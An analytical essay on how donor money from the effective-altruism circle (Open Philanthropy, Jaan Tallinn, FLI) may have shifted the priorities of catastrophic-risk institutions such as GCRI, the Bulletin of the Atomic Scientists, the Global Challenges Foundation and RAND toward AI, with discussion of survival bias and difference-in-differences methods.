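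In *AMA Seth Baum Global Catastrophic Risk Institute*, a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, the reasons Baum gave for working on AI had little to do with any donor. Baum said governments were writing their first AI policies, and the chance to influence them would not last. Those policies might then stay in place for a long time. Baum's work on corporate governance drew on experience of climate policy, where large companies also profit from the activity that creates the danger. When asked to rank the risks by how much could be done about them, Baum had no clear order.

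Publication counts also suggest that the money paid for extra work. GCRI published four works on subjects other than AI in 2018, and an average of 4.25 a year from 2019 to 2022. Its AI publications rose from two to an average of 3.25 a year. If Irlam's gifts had pushed other risks aside, the number of non-AI publications should have fallen. However, the baseline is only one year, and the later lists include forum posts and short commentaries, while the 2018 list includes two detailed models of nuclear war.

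Selection also played a role, since Irlam was backing something that already existed. He praised GCRI's "solid and important work", said it was one of the few American organizations on these issues, and hoped his donation would help it expand its research and outreach. These reasons explain why he chose GCRI, but not why the money went to AI rather than the other six topics.

Irlam seems to have found an institute already working on AI and paid it to do more of that work than it would have chosen to do with unrestricted money. This probably changed GCRI's priorities temporarily. Baum's stated wishes suggest that if Irlam had given the same $250,000 for general support, GCRI would have spent a good part of it on comparing risks.

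GCRI's use of its unrestricted money only partly supports this. Around the start of 2021 it received $209,000 from Tallinn, more than Irlam's gift for that year, and could have spent it on research into nuclear war or pandemics, but it published only on AI that year. Its general funds may have covered running costs while Irlam's paid for the research, or the staff may have wanted to concentrate on AI. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, GCRI was free enough to turn to nuclear risk and public commentary, even though it had received another gift for AI work.

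There is little sign that Tallinn's support rewarded GCRI for working on AI. The grant that followed the all-AI year was $15,000, the smallest GCRI ever received through SFF. However, SFF's evaluators change from round to round, and they may have objected to GCRI for reasons unrelated to its research topics.

Baum has more recently chosen to work mostly on subjects other than AI. Of 16 works dated 2025 or 2026 on Baum's website, four are mainly about AI, including the paper on manipulating a society's values that GCRI had already listed in 2024. Seven are about democracy and catastrophic risk, a subject Baum took up out of alarm at the 2024 American election and its aftermath. AI was advancing quickly in those years, and donors were offering far more money for work on it. This is one person's output, and most of it is commentary. Still, it is what one would expect from an outsider who takes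 AI seriously but doesn't put it first.

### Survival bias

GCRI had five core staff in 2021 and 2022, but by the end of 2024 only Baum remained. De Neufville left in 2021 and Owe in 2022, and Barrett left for a job at the Department of Homeland Security that he couldn't combine with his role at GCRI. Baum considered closing the institute.

In the 2024 report, Baum took "full responsibility" for GCRI's size, but also described a "siloed environment" in which single risks drew more interest than GCRI's work across them. The admission of fault is more convincing because an executive director has an obvious reason to blame donors' preferences. GCRI had already said in 2018 that donors almost always designated their money for specific risks, and that small organizations struggled to raise large sums because they were small. Donors' preferences probably held GCRI back, though they don't explain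 every departure.

If other institutes have had the same experience, a survey of the field today suffers from survival bias, the error of studying only those that lasted. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten outside institutes once existed. Five compared all the risks and had an AI share of 30%, and five worked mostly on AI and had a share of 80%. Their average was 55%. If three of the five general institutes run out of money, the seven that remain average

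(2 × 30 + 5 × 80)/7 = 66%

Outsiders appear to have moved 11 points towards AI, although no institute changed its priorities. If lineage institutions average 80% throughout, the gap between the two groups shrinks from 25 points to 14. The merits view predicts a shrinking gap, but here the gap shrinks only because donors liked single-risk work. An average weighted by staff numbers would move even before any institute closed, because GCRI has shrunk from five people to one.

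An analyst can reduce this bias by listing the institutes that existed in an early year, such as 2015, and following all of them, including any that later shrank or closed. This requires old annual reports, which can be hard to find after an institute closes. Even GCRI, which still exists, has moved to a new website and expects the old one, which has its yearly accounts of who paid for what, to go offline soon.

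## Institutions funded mainly from elsewhere

To avoid survivorship bias, a comparison group needs institutions that could last without the donors in question. Scientists and engineers from the wartime atomic bomb project founded the oldest candidate, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in 1945. It publishes a free website and a bimonthly magazine about human-made threats, and sets the Doomsday Clock, a symbol of how close humanity is to destroying itself. Its founders can't have got their concerns from Bostrom or Yudkowsky, who were born in the 1970s.

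### Who pays for the Bulletin

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2025 Annual Report* gives revenue of $3.5 million for the year to June 2025. Individual and corporate donors supplied 34% and new foundation grants 19%. Another 12% was money set aside from earlier years, and 12% came from the magazine and other sources. The remaining 23% was donated work, such as articles written for free.

The foundations with the longest records here fund work on peace and nuclear weapons. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* lists seven grants to the Bulletin between 2005 and 2019, totaling $2.79 million. The MacArthur Foundation has given general operating support, which the Bulletin could spend as it liked. Carnegie renewed its general support for three years in September 2025 (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2025).

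One of the three funders, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), has also contributed to the Bulletin. FLI's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025) records a recommended grant of $315,975 for articles on how AI developers gain power in politics, information control and military systems. FLI published this record on July 8, 2025, eight days after the Bulletin's financial year ended, so the 2025 accounts may well not include the grant. If the Bulletin books the whole grant in a year with revenue of $3.5 million, its exposure share will be at least 9%. Excluding donated work from revenue, since no funder paid for it, raises the share to about 12%.

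The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no grant to the Bulletin in any round. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the list omits money Tallinn gives by other routes, such as his seed funding for CSER.

The Bulletin's own donor lists help show, for some years, whether the three funders supported it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Annual Report 2020* names hundreds of donors but none of the three funders. It also counts 49 anonymous donors, grouped by size of gift. Even if each gave the maximum for their group, the anonymous gifts came to about $181,000, or 8% of that year's income excluding donated work. The three funders can't have supplied much more than that in 2020 unless their money passed through another charity.

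The 2022 accounts leave much more room for doubt. The Bulletin's 2024 annual report shows $4.23 million in new foundation support in the 2022 financial year, followed by only $204,000 and $418,000 in the next two. It says the 2022 total included large multi-year contributions for work on biological risk and for building up the organization, but it doesn't name the donors alongside the figures. Open Philanthropy was one of the major funders of biosecurity at the time, but nothing in these accounts connects it to the money.

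New gifts and grants over the three years totalled $8.16 million, of which the 2022 foundation support was 52%. Without the donors' names, the Bulletin's exposure share for the period could be anywhere from zero to about half. The true figure is probably well below half, since the Bulletin's usual foundations likely provided some of the money. Any biosecurity grant from Open Philanthropy would also have shifted the Bulletin's focus away from AI, if it affected the balance of subjects at all.

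### How AI joined the older threats

In January 2020 the Bulletin moved the Clock to 100 seconds to midnight. Rachel Bronson, then its president, wrote that nuclear war and climate change were the main reasons. The January 2021 statement ended with 15 steps for world leaders. Seven concerned nuclear weapons or relations between nuclear powers, five concerned climate change, and the others dealt with biological research, misinformation and the treatment of government scientists. None mentioned AI, although the Bulletin's executive chair, Jerry Brown, warned in the same report about the growing power of AI and cyber technology.

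AI became much more prominent after the release of ChatGPT. In a newsletter reproduced in Salisbury CND's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, January 1, 2024* (2024), Sara Goudarzi wrote that AI had taken up "a generous amount of real estate" in the Bulletin during 2023. The Clock statement of January 2024 had a section on the dangers of AI. By January 2026, when the Clock moved to 85 seconds to midnight, its closest ever, international guidelines on AI were one of the Bulletin's four main demands. The others were limits on nuclear arsenals, action on fossil fuels and climate damage, and agreements on biological threats.

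FLI's grant came too late to explain this change. It also paid for a subject the Bulletin was already covering, since its review of 2024 mentions stories on the technology industry's influence over politics and journalism. FLI seems to have picked a publication that shared one of its concerns. The grant may still increase the number of such articles from 2025 onwards, so an analyst would do better to use the Bulletin's work from before that July.

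The Bulletin doesn't rank its four subjects, and the Clock combines them into a single time. The Bulletin's magazine gives some idea of how much attention each subject gets. Its five regular issues of 2025 had themes of nuclear materials, environmental tipping points, pandemics, geopolitical flashpoints and the Trump administration's effect on global order. The anniversary issue in December looked ahead in all four areas, one of which covers AI together with other disruptive technologies. If the four areas got equal space, AI's share would be below 25%.

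That share partly reflects the news. The Bulletin's most-read article of 2025, with about 431,000 page views, was about an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that the United States was considering attacking. A publication with half a million monthly readers has to cover a war, while a research institute can stay with one subject for years. An editor who runs several articles on Iran during a war hasn't necessarily concluded that Iran is a greater threat to humanity than AI.

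### Ties through people

Tallinn has sat on the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors since at least 2020. The board had 30 members that year, many of them Nobel laureates. Rees was also a member, so two of CSER's three founders were on it. A separate board of experts, the Science and Security Board, sets the Clock.

Even so, a sponsor can affect the Bulletin's priorities. In an obituary of the biologist David Baltimore, the Bulletin credits him, as a board member, with helping to increase its capacity and commitment to cover biosecurity. Tallinn could have done the same for AI without giving money. But there is no similar account of his influence, and the news is an obvious explanation for AI's rise in 2023.

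Tallinn helped the Bulletin raise money by speaking at its annual fundraising event on November 12, 2025. The event was about AI as an existential risk and raised more than $235,000. The other two speakers were Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Collin Van Son, who had won the Bulletin's prize for new writers with an article about a nuclear command base.

A year earlier, the same event had featured a newspaper columnist and a discussion of the American election, and had raised $225,000, about as much as the event on AI. The main sponsors in 2025 included Brown and several sponsors of the 2020 dinner, such as the Crown Family and William and Eleanor Revelle. Nothing in the list suggests that the topic attracted a new group of donors from the AI world.

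Toby Ord, the FHI philosopher, was a donor with clearer ties to the lineage. He gave the Bulletin part of the proceeds from *The Precipice* and praised its move towards "a wider set of existential risks". The Bulletin thanks him with a short profile, but his name isn't in its list of donors for 2020, so anyone who searched only that list would have missed him. He may have given anonymously, through another body or in a different year.

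Other links involve no money. According to Salisbury CND's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists December 15th 2022* (2022), the 2022 writers' prize went to Christian Ruhl and Haydn Belfield, the CSER project manager whom Tallinn later supported. The Bulletin also briefs advocacy groups, including FLI and older disarmament campaigns, before each Clock announcement.

These ties make it hard to call the Bulletin wholly separate from the lineage, but most of them connect people who already had their own views. The Bulletin had spent decades explaining how a technology could destroy civilization, so people worried about AI naturally sought it out. Its records from before 2022 are the best outside evidence in this group. They show little sign of lineage money, and they show that the Bulletin gave AI little attention until the technology itself became news.

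### Swedish money and Oxford authors

Judged by funding alone, the Global Challenges Foundation would be an ideal outsider. László Szombatfalvy, a Hungarian refugee who made a fortune on the Swedish stock market, founded it in 2012 and funded it himself. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no grant to it, and a foundation with its own endowment has little need for one.

That judgement would not account for who wrote the foundation's best-known early publication, *12 Risks that Threaten Human Civilisation* (2015). Dennis Pamlin, who managed the project for the foundation, wrote it with Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at FHI. MIRI had published Armstrong's short book on the dangers of AI the year before.

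The 2015 report gave rough probabilities for what it called infinite impact, meaning that humanity dies out or civilization collapses and never recovers.

| Risk | Probability of infinite impact | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 100 years |
| Extreme climate change | 0.01% | 200 years |
| Nuclear war | 0.005% | 100 years |

The range for AI runs from zero to 1,000 times the figure for climate change and 2,000 times the figure for nuclear war. A range that wide is an admission that the risk was unknown, but a reader looking for the greatest threat to human survival would still have concluded that it was AI.

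Szombatfalvy, a Swedish financier with no stake in the argument, paid for the report, which made it independent of the three funders. But one of its two authors worked for Bostrom, so the judgement that ranked AI first came at least partly from the institute whose influence the comparison is meant to test. Someone who sorted institutions only by their donors could miss this tie and count the report as striking confirmation of the lineage's view.

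The same thing happened with the foundation's next report, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, which it produced with the Global Priorities Project, a joint venture of FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism. In both years the foundation hired people who had thought about these risks for a long time, and in a small field that meant people from the lineage. This was an understandable choice for a new foundation, and it gave the lineage's ideas a respectable outside publisher without any lineage donor having to pay.

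Later reports allow a rough comparison between different authors with the same funder. The foundation has since turned to a wider group of academics. Its recent annual reports cover AI alongside climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction and asteroids, and treat it mainly as a danger in military decision-making. AI was previously presented as the largest possible cause of extinction, and is now presented as a factor that could make war more likely.

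Founders and money usually change together, but here grant money from the lineage stays at about zero throughout, so it can't explain any difference between the reports. The shift suggests that authors from the lineage directly affected how the foundation described AI.

It can't show how large the difference was, because the reports changed in other ways too. The recent ones explain how the world governs each risk and don't put a probability on extinction. The foundation may also have asked for a chapter on military AI, whatever its authors thought of superintelligence, because governments can negotiate about military AI now. And Armstrong's wide range may have reflected the evidence better than a report that leaves the question out.

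### Stockholm, Victoria and Davos

Three other institutions have no known grants from the three funders, and none appears in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list. The Stockholm Resilience Centre, at Stockholm University, studies how people and ecosystems depend on each other. The Cascade Institute, at Royal Roads University in Canada, studies polycrisis, in which crises in different systems set off or worsen one another. The World Economic Forum, which holds the yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, publishes a *Global Risks Report* based on a survey of experts.

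The Stockholm centre's research on AI starts from environmental concerns. Victor Galaz, a political scientist there, led the paper *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability*, written with a research group at Princeton. Farms increasingly use networks of sensors, and AI analyses the data to save water and fertilizer. The paper warns that a system trained in one place may give bad advice in another, that a few companies could come to control most environmental analysis, and that a cyberattack could spread through many farms at once. Each of these could turn a local fault into a widespread food supply failure.

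GCRI counts this paper among its nine publications of 2021. A search of the Stockholm centre's funding would find no link to GCRI, even though the two shared this research on AI. Gordon Irlam's earmarked gifts may even have paid for some of the work, though an analyst would credit the paper to an environmental centre in Sweden.

The tie is weak, and Galaz may have influenced GCRI more than the reverse. The paper contains nothing about machines escaping human control, and its focus on farming and connected systems is typical of research in Stockholm. His later book, *Dark Machines* (2025), also deals with the effects of AI and automation on the living planet.

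The share of the Cascade Institute's work that concerns AI is harder to estimate. Its researchers study how crises are linked, such as when a drought raises food prices and then brings down a government. AI could strengthen many of these links, for instance by spreading false information during a crisis. Because the institute focuses on links between risks, it has little reason to ask which single risk should take priority.

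The Forum publishes a ranking and is the only one of the three to give figures comparing AI with other dangers. For the 2026 report, it surveyed more than 1,300 experts about 33 risks. They ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th for severity over the next two years and fifth over the next ten. In the 2025 report, AI was 31st and sixth. Extreme weather, biodiversity loss and critical changes to the Earth's natural systems were the top three ten-year risks in both reports.

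The Forum's independence is limited in other ways. Large companies fund it, including several that develop AI, and they may prefer mild descriptions of the technology's dangers. It also has at least one personal link to the lineage because, according to the Bulletin's profile of Ord, he has advised it. One adviser is unlikely to have changed the answers of 1,300 people, many of whom will have read about AI risk in the general press.

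| Body | Main source of money | Known tie to the lineage | Recent treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | Individuals and foundations | FLI grant in 2025, Tallinn on a board | One of four main demands in 2026 |
| Global Challenges Foundation | Szombatfalvy's endowment | FHI authors in 2015 and 2016 | Mainly military decision-making |
| Stockholm Resilience Centre | Public and foundation grants | Shared paper with GCRI | Effects on the environment |
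| Cascade Institute | Canadian foundations | None known | One influence on linked crises |
| World Economic Forum | Member companies | Advice from Ord | 5th of 33 over ten years in 2026 |

None of the five institutions clearly puts AI first today, which is roughly what the founder-effect view predicts. But they also have different purposes from lineage institutions, and some of those differences would keep them from putting AI first whatever their founders believed.

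### When institutions answer different questions

Time horizon alone can make a large difference to how experts rank AI among other risks. In the Forum's 2026 survey, AI ranked 25 places higher over ten years than over two, although the same experts, with the same donors, training and reading, answered both parts. If eight more years can change the ranking that much, some of the gap between the Forum and an institute that considers the next century must come from their different time horizons.

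Fast progress in AI adds to the problem, because risks usually considered long-term may arrive soon. People who expect machines to match the best human researchers within a few years will worry about AI over almost any time horizon. Someone who expects this in 2060 could have the same fears about superintelligence and still leave it out of a ten-year ranking. If a survey asks only for rankings, we can't tell whether people who leave AI out doubt that it is dangerous or just expect the danger later.

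The definition of a risk matters just as much. The Forum's definition covers events that would harm a significant part of the world's population, economy or natural resources, and a bad drought can do that without threatening human survival. FHI cared most about outcomes from which humanity would never recover. Take two invented hazards:

| Hazard (invented) | Chance of serious disruption in ten years | Chance of human extinction |
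|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.0001% |
| B | 10% | 1% |

An institution that ranks risks by disruption will put A first, because A is eight times as likely to do serious damage. One that ranks them by extinction will put B first by a factor of 10,000. If A is extreme weather and B is AI, an analyst who compares the two lists will find a wide gap in priorities even if the institutions agree on every number in the table.

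The lists also divide the risks differently. The Forum counts misinformation and cyber insecurity separately from AI, and in 2026 its experts ranked them second and sixth among risks over the next two years. AI makes it easier to produce misinformation and carry out cyberattacks, so some concern about AI is probably counted under those headings. In its 2021 statement, the Bulletin similarly called for action on online misinformation and didn't mention AI. A broad category for AI, like the one an AI safety institute would use, would have scored higher in both cases.

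Mission and training cause a deeper difficulty. The Stockholm centre exists to study ecosystems, so its low AI share mostly reflects a choice of subject made before any judgement about AI. For the same reason, researchers in AI ethics can't serve as the outside group for the simple test. The Cascade Institute's interest in connections similarly affects its AI share. Both institutions' research could show whether outsiders find the lineage's arguments convincing, but the size of their AI programmes can't.

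Funders interested in existential risk tend to give money to institutions that compare catastrophic risks, and most such institutions have accepted some at some point. Institutions with the least lineage money often study something else or rank a different kind of harm. A strict limit on exposure share would therefore fill the outside group with ecologists, journalists and business surveys, and much of the gap between the groups would come from differences in profession.

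An analyst could make better use of these bodies by asking senior researchers at each one to estimate the chance that AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change will each kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the chance that each will cause extinction. The answers would then share a time horizon and a definition. It would also help to ask who first persuaded them that AI was dangerous, or why they remain unpersuaded, because the authorship of the 2015 report shows how easily the lineage's estimates can be published under another institution's name.

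## RAND, Johns Hopkins and the Nuclear Threat Initiative before and after Open Philanthropy grants

Three American institutions are older than effective altruism and later received large grants from Open Philanthropy, so an analyst can compare their work before and after the grants. The RAND Corporation, a research organization that mostly advises the US government, dates from 1946. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies epidemics and biological weapons, opened in 1998. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works against weapons of mass destruction, was founded in 2001 and later expanded into biosecurity.

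The Johns Hopkins centre and NTI got their first large grants in 2017, at least five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. RAND got its first large gift for AI five months after the release, when excitement about ChatGPT could also have drawn it towards AI. If Open Philanthropy's money alone leads institutions to shift towards AI, the effect should be visible at the two biosecurity grantees before 2022.

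### Subtracting the change that would have happened anyway

A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the grant from the effects of everything else that changed over the same period. The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at similar institutions that got no grant. The figures here are invented.

| Group (invented) | AI share before | AI share after | Change |
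|---|---|---|---|
| Funded institutions | 10% | 30% | +20 points |
| Unfunded institutions | 5% | 15% | +10 points |

The estimated effect of the grants is 20 − 10, or 10 percentage points. The funded group's higher starting point doesn't affect this estimate, and neither does any event that added the same number of points to both groups.

The method assumes that without the grants the two groups would have changed in parallel. In this example, the funded group would have risen by 10 points, to 20%, but nobody can observe that. If it would have risen by 17 points, perhaps because it employed more technologists, the grants added only three. In general,

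estimate = true effect + (funded group's change without grants − unfunded group's change)

The release of ChatGPT makes this assumption harder to defend. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) reported that AI had since become one of the hottest topics in Congress. If this attention tripled every institution's AI share, a share of 10% would become 30% and a share of 5% would become 15%, as in the table, even if the grants had no effect. The two groups would have changed by the same ratio but by different numbers of percentage points, and an analyst rarely knows in advance which scale is right.

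The assumption is easier to believe if the groups followed similar trends for several years before the grants. Even then, they could have reacted differently to ChatGPT, which had no precedent in those years.

Finding unfunded institutions is also hard. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists took up AI in 2023 with little lineage money, but a magazine follows the news more closely than a research institute. Think tanks in Washington are more like RAND, though some have indirect ties to the same donor. For example, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy got its money from another think tank, Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI governance, according to Matsakis. Someone who checked only for direct grants might put the institute in the unfunded group and subtract too much.

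### Johns Hopkins and the donor's interest in pandemics

Before 2017 the Johns Hopkins centre relied heavily on US government grants and contracts. It also received unrestricted money from UPMC, the Pittsburgh health system that housed it until it moved to Johns Hopkins. In January 2017 Open Philanthropy gave the centre $16 million over three years, which was Open Philanthropy's largest biosecurity grant at the time.

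Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) estimated that the centre's yearly budget would rise from $5.3 million to about $8 million. The grant itself came to $5.3 million a year, so the budget might have been expected to double. But about $1.3 million a year replaced the lost UPMC money, and another $1.5 million let staff stop taking on projects they thought less important. Taking both from the total gives

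5.3 + 5.3 − 1.3 − 1.5 = 7.8

The centre's exposure share was therefore about two-thirds, while its budget grew by only about half.

Open Philanthropy was open about wanting to influence the centre's work. It thought biosecurity researchers were doing little or nothing on global catastrophes, and noted that the centre gave these risks a lower priority than it did. The centre agreed to spend about a third of its total funding and staff time on global catastrophes, which comes to roughly $2.7 million a year, or half the grant. Open Philanthropy also planned to give ongoing advice on which projects should come first.

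This is better evidence of redirection than most grant records contain, because Open Philanthropy described the difference in priorities before making the grant. But the centre was already interested in extreme pandemics, and Open Philanthropy had picked it as the leading American think tank in the field. Open Philanthropy also argued that the grant would make the centre more independent, since government contracts had kept staff from the projects they valued most. Some of the money may have moved the centre towards its donor's priorities while the rest let staff follow their own.

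None of this concerned AI. According to NonProfit PRO's *JHU Center for Health Security Receives $16M Grant from Open Philanthropy Project*, the centre's stated aims for the money included assessing how new technologies could reduce or increase biological risks. That wording could cover AI, but it could equally cover cheaper ways of making viruses.

### NTI and the official who changed sides

Former US senator Sam Nunn and philanthropist Ted Turner founded NTI to reduce the dangers from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Elizabeth Cameron, who had worked on health security at the White House, joined in March 2017 to lead its biosecurity programme. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to the programme seven months later.

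Open Philanthropy's *Nuclear Threat Initiative* lists confidence in Cameron and NTI's record of working with foreign governments on nuclear security among the main reasons for the grant. The $6 million was to cover three years and included $2.1 million for staff, $2.65 million for the direct costs of projects and only $750,000 for ideas that came up later. Open Philanthropy did not expect the programme to get much general support elsewhere, so losing Open Philanthropy's funding would probably have made the programme much smaller.

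The second grant also brought an expert from Open Philanthropy into NTI. Jaime Yassif had investigated the 2017 grants to NTI and Johns Hopkins for Open Philanthropy, and NTI then announced that Yassif would join it as a senior fellow to carry out the projects that a new $1.9 million grant would fund. Experts often move between donors and institutes, and nothing suggests that this move was improper. But ideas about catastrophic biological risk came to NTI through Yassif as well as through the money, and an analyst who looked only at the accounts would attribute Yassif's influence to the money too.

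The stated purposes of the grants suggest a gradual change of emphasis. In 2017 Open Philanthropy expected NTI to show only "a moderate level of engagement" with ideas about global catastrophes. Good Ventures' *Nuclear Threat Initiative* describes the 2018 grant as support for projects to reduce global catastrophic biological risks, and most of the later grants have a similar purpose. These descriptions are the donor's, however, and NTI may have continued much the same work under a name its main supporter preferred.

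| Grantee | Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins | January 2017 | $16.0 million | General support and catastrophic pandemics |
| Johns Hopkins | September 2019 | $20.2 million | Biosecurity and global catastrophes |
| Johns Hopkins | 2023 | $10.0 million | Biosecurity and catastrophic pandemics |
| NTI | October 2017 | $6.0 million | Biosecurity programme |
| NTI | November 2018 | $1.9 million | Biological Weapons Convention and diplomacy |
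| NTI | February 2020 | $8.0 million | Biosecurity programme |
| NTI | May 2020 | $0.5 million | COVID-19 |
| NTI | December 2021 | $1.25 million | Catastrophic biological risks |
| NTI | 2023 | $7.8 million | Safeguards on gene synthesis, and biological weapons |

The grants in the table total $46.2 million for Johns Hopkins and $25.5 million for NTI. Johns Hopkins also received smaller sums for training, including $3.9 million from Open Philanthropy for its doctoral programme.

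### AI as a biosecurity subject

None of the purposes in the table mentions AI, even in 2023. Open Philanthropy gave NTI's grant that year partly to make it harder to order dangerous genetic material, and described the Johns Hopkins grant as support for work on pandemics. So for at least five years, a donor with a large AI programme of its own gave both institutions their main support from the lineage without listing AI work as a purpose.

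Biosecurity researchers now have their own reason to study AI. The danger from engineered pathogens depends partly on how much skill it takes to make them, and a chatbot that explains laboratory methods or software that designs proteins could reduce the skill needed. An institute that has worked for years on the risks of cheap gene synthesis would naturally ask the same questions about these tools, whoever funded it.

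It is also hard to credit Open Philanthropy's money with any rise in AI work at Johns Hopkins after 2022, because the grants shrank around that time. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* describes a grant worth $6.7 million a year from late 2019, but the grant that followed in 2023 was worth only $3.3 million. The donor could still have influenced the centre through advice, or because the centre wanted its next grant to be larger.

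Papers on how AI might help someone make a virus would also be hard to count. Suppose an institute publishes ten papers, three of them on this subject and the rest unrelated to AI. Its AI share is 30% if the three count as AI and zero if they count as biology. An analyst has to choose a rule before looking at the results and apply it to earlier years too. Otherwise the AI share could jump in 2023 just because the analyst had begun to notice AI.

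### RAND before Matheny

General Henry "Hap" Arnold of the US Army Air Forces created RAND to keep the United States ahead in technology. It became an independent nonprofit two years later with help from the Ford Foundation, according to *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy's Most Important Partners*. Most of its money still comes from government agencies that want answers to particular questions.

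RAND's first money from Open Philanthropy's circle was for work unrelated to extreme risks. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* describes a $103,000 grant from Good Ventures for a report on legalizing marijuana in Vermont. Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $30,751 for exploratory research on how to make sure AI systems work as intended. Muehlhauser, the former MIRI director, investigated that grant, so people in the lineage were interested in RAND's AI work before they provided much funding for it.

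Jason Matheny became RAND's chief executive in the summer of 2022. He had earlier worked at Oxford, where he had ties to FHI. CNAS's *Dr. Jason Matheny* also mentions the Center for Biosecurity, apparently an earlier name for the Johns Hopkins centre. In 2019 he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the centre's funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

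Matheny was concerned about technology from the start at RAND. *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'*, a RAND interview from August 2022, lists preventing technological disaster as one of three priorities, along with strengthening democracies against their rivals and countering the decline of facts in public debate. Matheny's example of a dangerous technology was making a virus from scratch, which cost about $100,000, while developing a vaccine cost more than $1 billion. Matheny hoped to be remembered for "reducing the risk of human extinction by .00000001 percent or greater". The interview came before ChatGPT and the large gifts.

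### The gifts to RAND

| Date | Amount | What Matheny used it for |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training and the research fund |
| August 2024 | $6.0 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training, the research fund, a graduate school and China studies |

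These five gifts total $27 million. Open Philanthropy gave another $14 million, which Matheny assigned to biosecurity. In 2025 Tallinn added $1 million for the Technology and Security Policy Center through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, plus $22,000 in matching money, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*.

Formally, Open Philanthropy earmarked none of its gifts in the table, and Matheny could spend the money as he chose. But Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* lists the largest gift under risks from advanced AI, and Good Ventures notes that a member of the donor's AI policy team recommended the August 2024 gift. A chief executive who wanted more such gifts would have known what kind of work the donor hoped for. Still, Matheny's freedom was real, since Good Ventures records that part of the 2025 gift went to a research centre on China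 and to RAND's graduate school.

Open Philanthropy's $16 million in 2023 was less than 5% of RAND's revenue that year, which was more than $350 million. That share understates the donor's importance, because most of RAND's revenue pays for research on clients' questions. In *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, an interview with Schneider, Matheny said that foundations and some unusually open government projects had given RAND at least as much unconstrained money as it had in its early years. Fellows in its new technology policy programme could spend about 80% of their time on subjects they chose.

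In the 2025 financial year, contributions made up $59.2 million of RAND's $469.7 million in revenue. RAND's *How We're Funded* names Tallinn and Longview among its larger donors. It also lists the National Philanthropic Trust twice, once "as recommended by Coefficient Giving" and once with no adviser named. RAND breaks down its revenue by client and type of donor, so the share of its technology centre's funding that comes from these donors is unknown. That share must be far higher than for RAND as a whole, since the centre received $7 million from Open Philanthropy and Tallinn in gifts designated for it.

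### Three causes in ten months

Within about ten months, RAND got a new chief executive, ChatGPT came out and the first large gift arrived. If the three effects simply add up, then

change in AI share = effect of Matheny + effect of ChatGPT + effect of the gifts

A comparison with similar think tanks could remove the effect of ChatGPT if ChatGPT affected them all equally. The comparison would not separate Matheny's effect from that of the gifts, because no other think tank hired him.

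Matheny's leadership of RAND and the gifts are also causally linked. Good Ventures' announcement of the first gift, *RAND Corporation*, reported that Open Philanthropy had been impressed by Matheny's work at Georgetown, in the White House and at IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. Matheny therefore helped to bring in the money and then decided how to spend it. The gifts are thus partly a mediator of his influence. He is also a confounder for anyone measuring their effect, because he could have moved RAND towards AI by other means, such as hiring or seeking government contracts.

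RAND's board chose Matheny from more than 200 candidates. He had ties to FHI and effective altruism, so they could have influenced RAND's priorities through his appointment even if Open Philanthropy had given nothing.

Comparing the AI output of RAND's technology centre with that of its health and education researchers might help show how much the gifts mattered. Both groups have the same chief executive and have heard the same news about ChatGPT, but the AI gifts were mostly for work outside health and education. If the technology centre's AI output rose much faster, the gifts would look more important. The comparison is imperfect, because ChatGPT raised different questions for security researchers than for education researchers, and Matheny directed the gifts to the subjects he cared about. RAND may also have few unaffected researchers left to compare, since it describes its experts as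 studying AI in nearly every area of policy.

### The controversy over influence

Press criticism of these grants began in October 2023. Fortune (2023) relayed a Politico report that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared this network would draw Congress's attention to long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict technology companies now. Later that month, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that RAND had helped to draft.

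Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate's commerce committee, took up the matter in a letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He wrote that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress shortly before. He also pointed out that Matheny was a trustee of the body that oversees Anthropic and sat on the board of the Horizon Institute, which uses Open Philanthropy's money to place AI fellows in government.

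These links deserve attention, but Cruz overstated them. His letter called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning OpenAI and Anthropic, but its main funders were Moskovitz and Tuna. Moskovitz did have a stake in Anthropic, which he moved to his charity in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner. Cruz's larger complaint was that RAND had helped the government censor social media, and he attacked a RAND paper on misinformation from generative AI. That paper fits poorly with the theory that lineage donors set RAND's agenda, since misinformation was never their main worry about AI.

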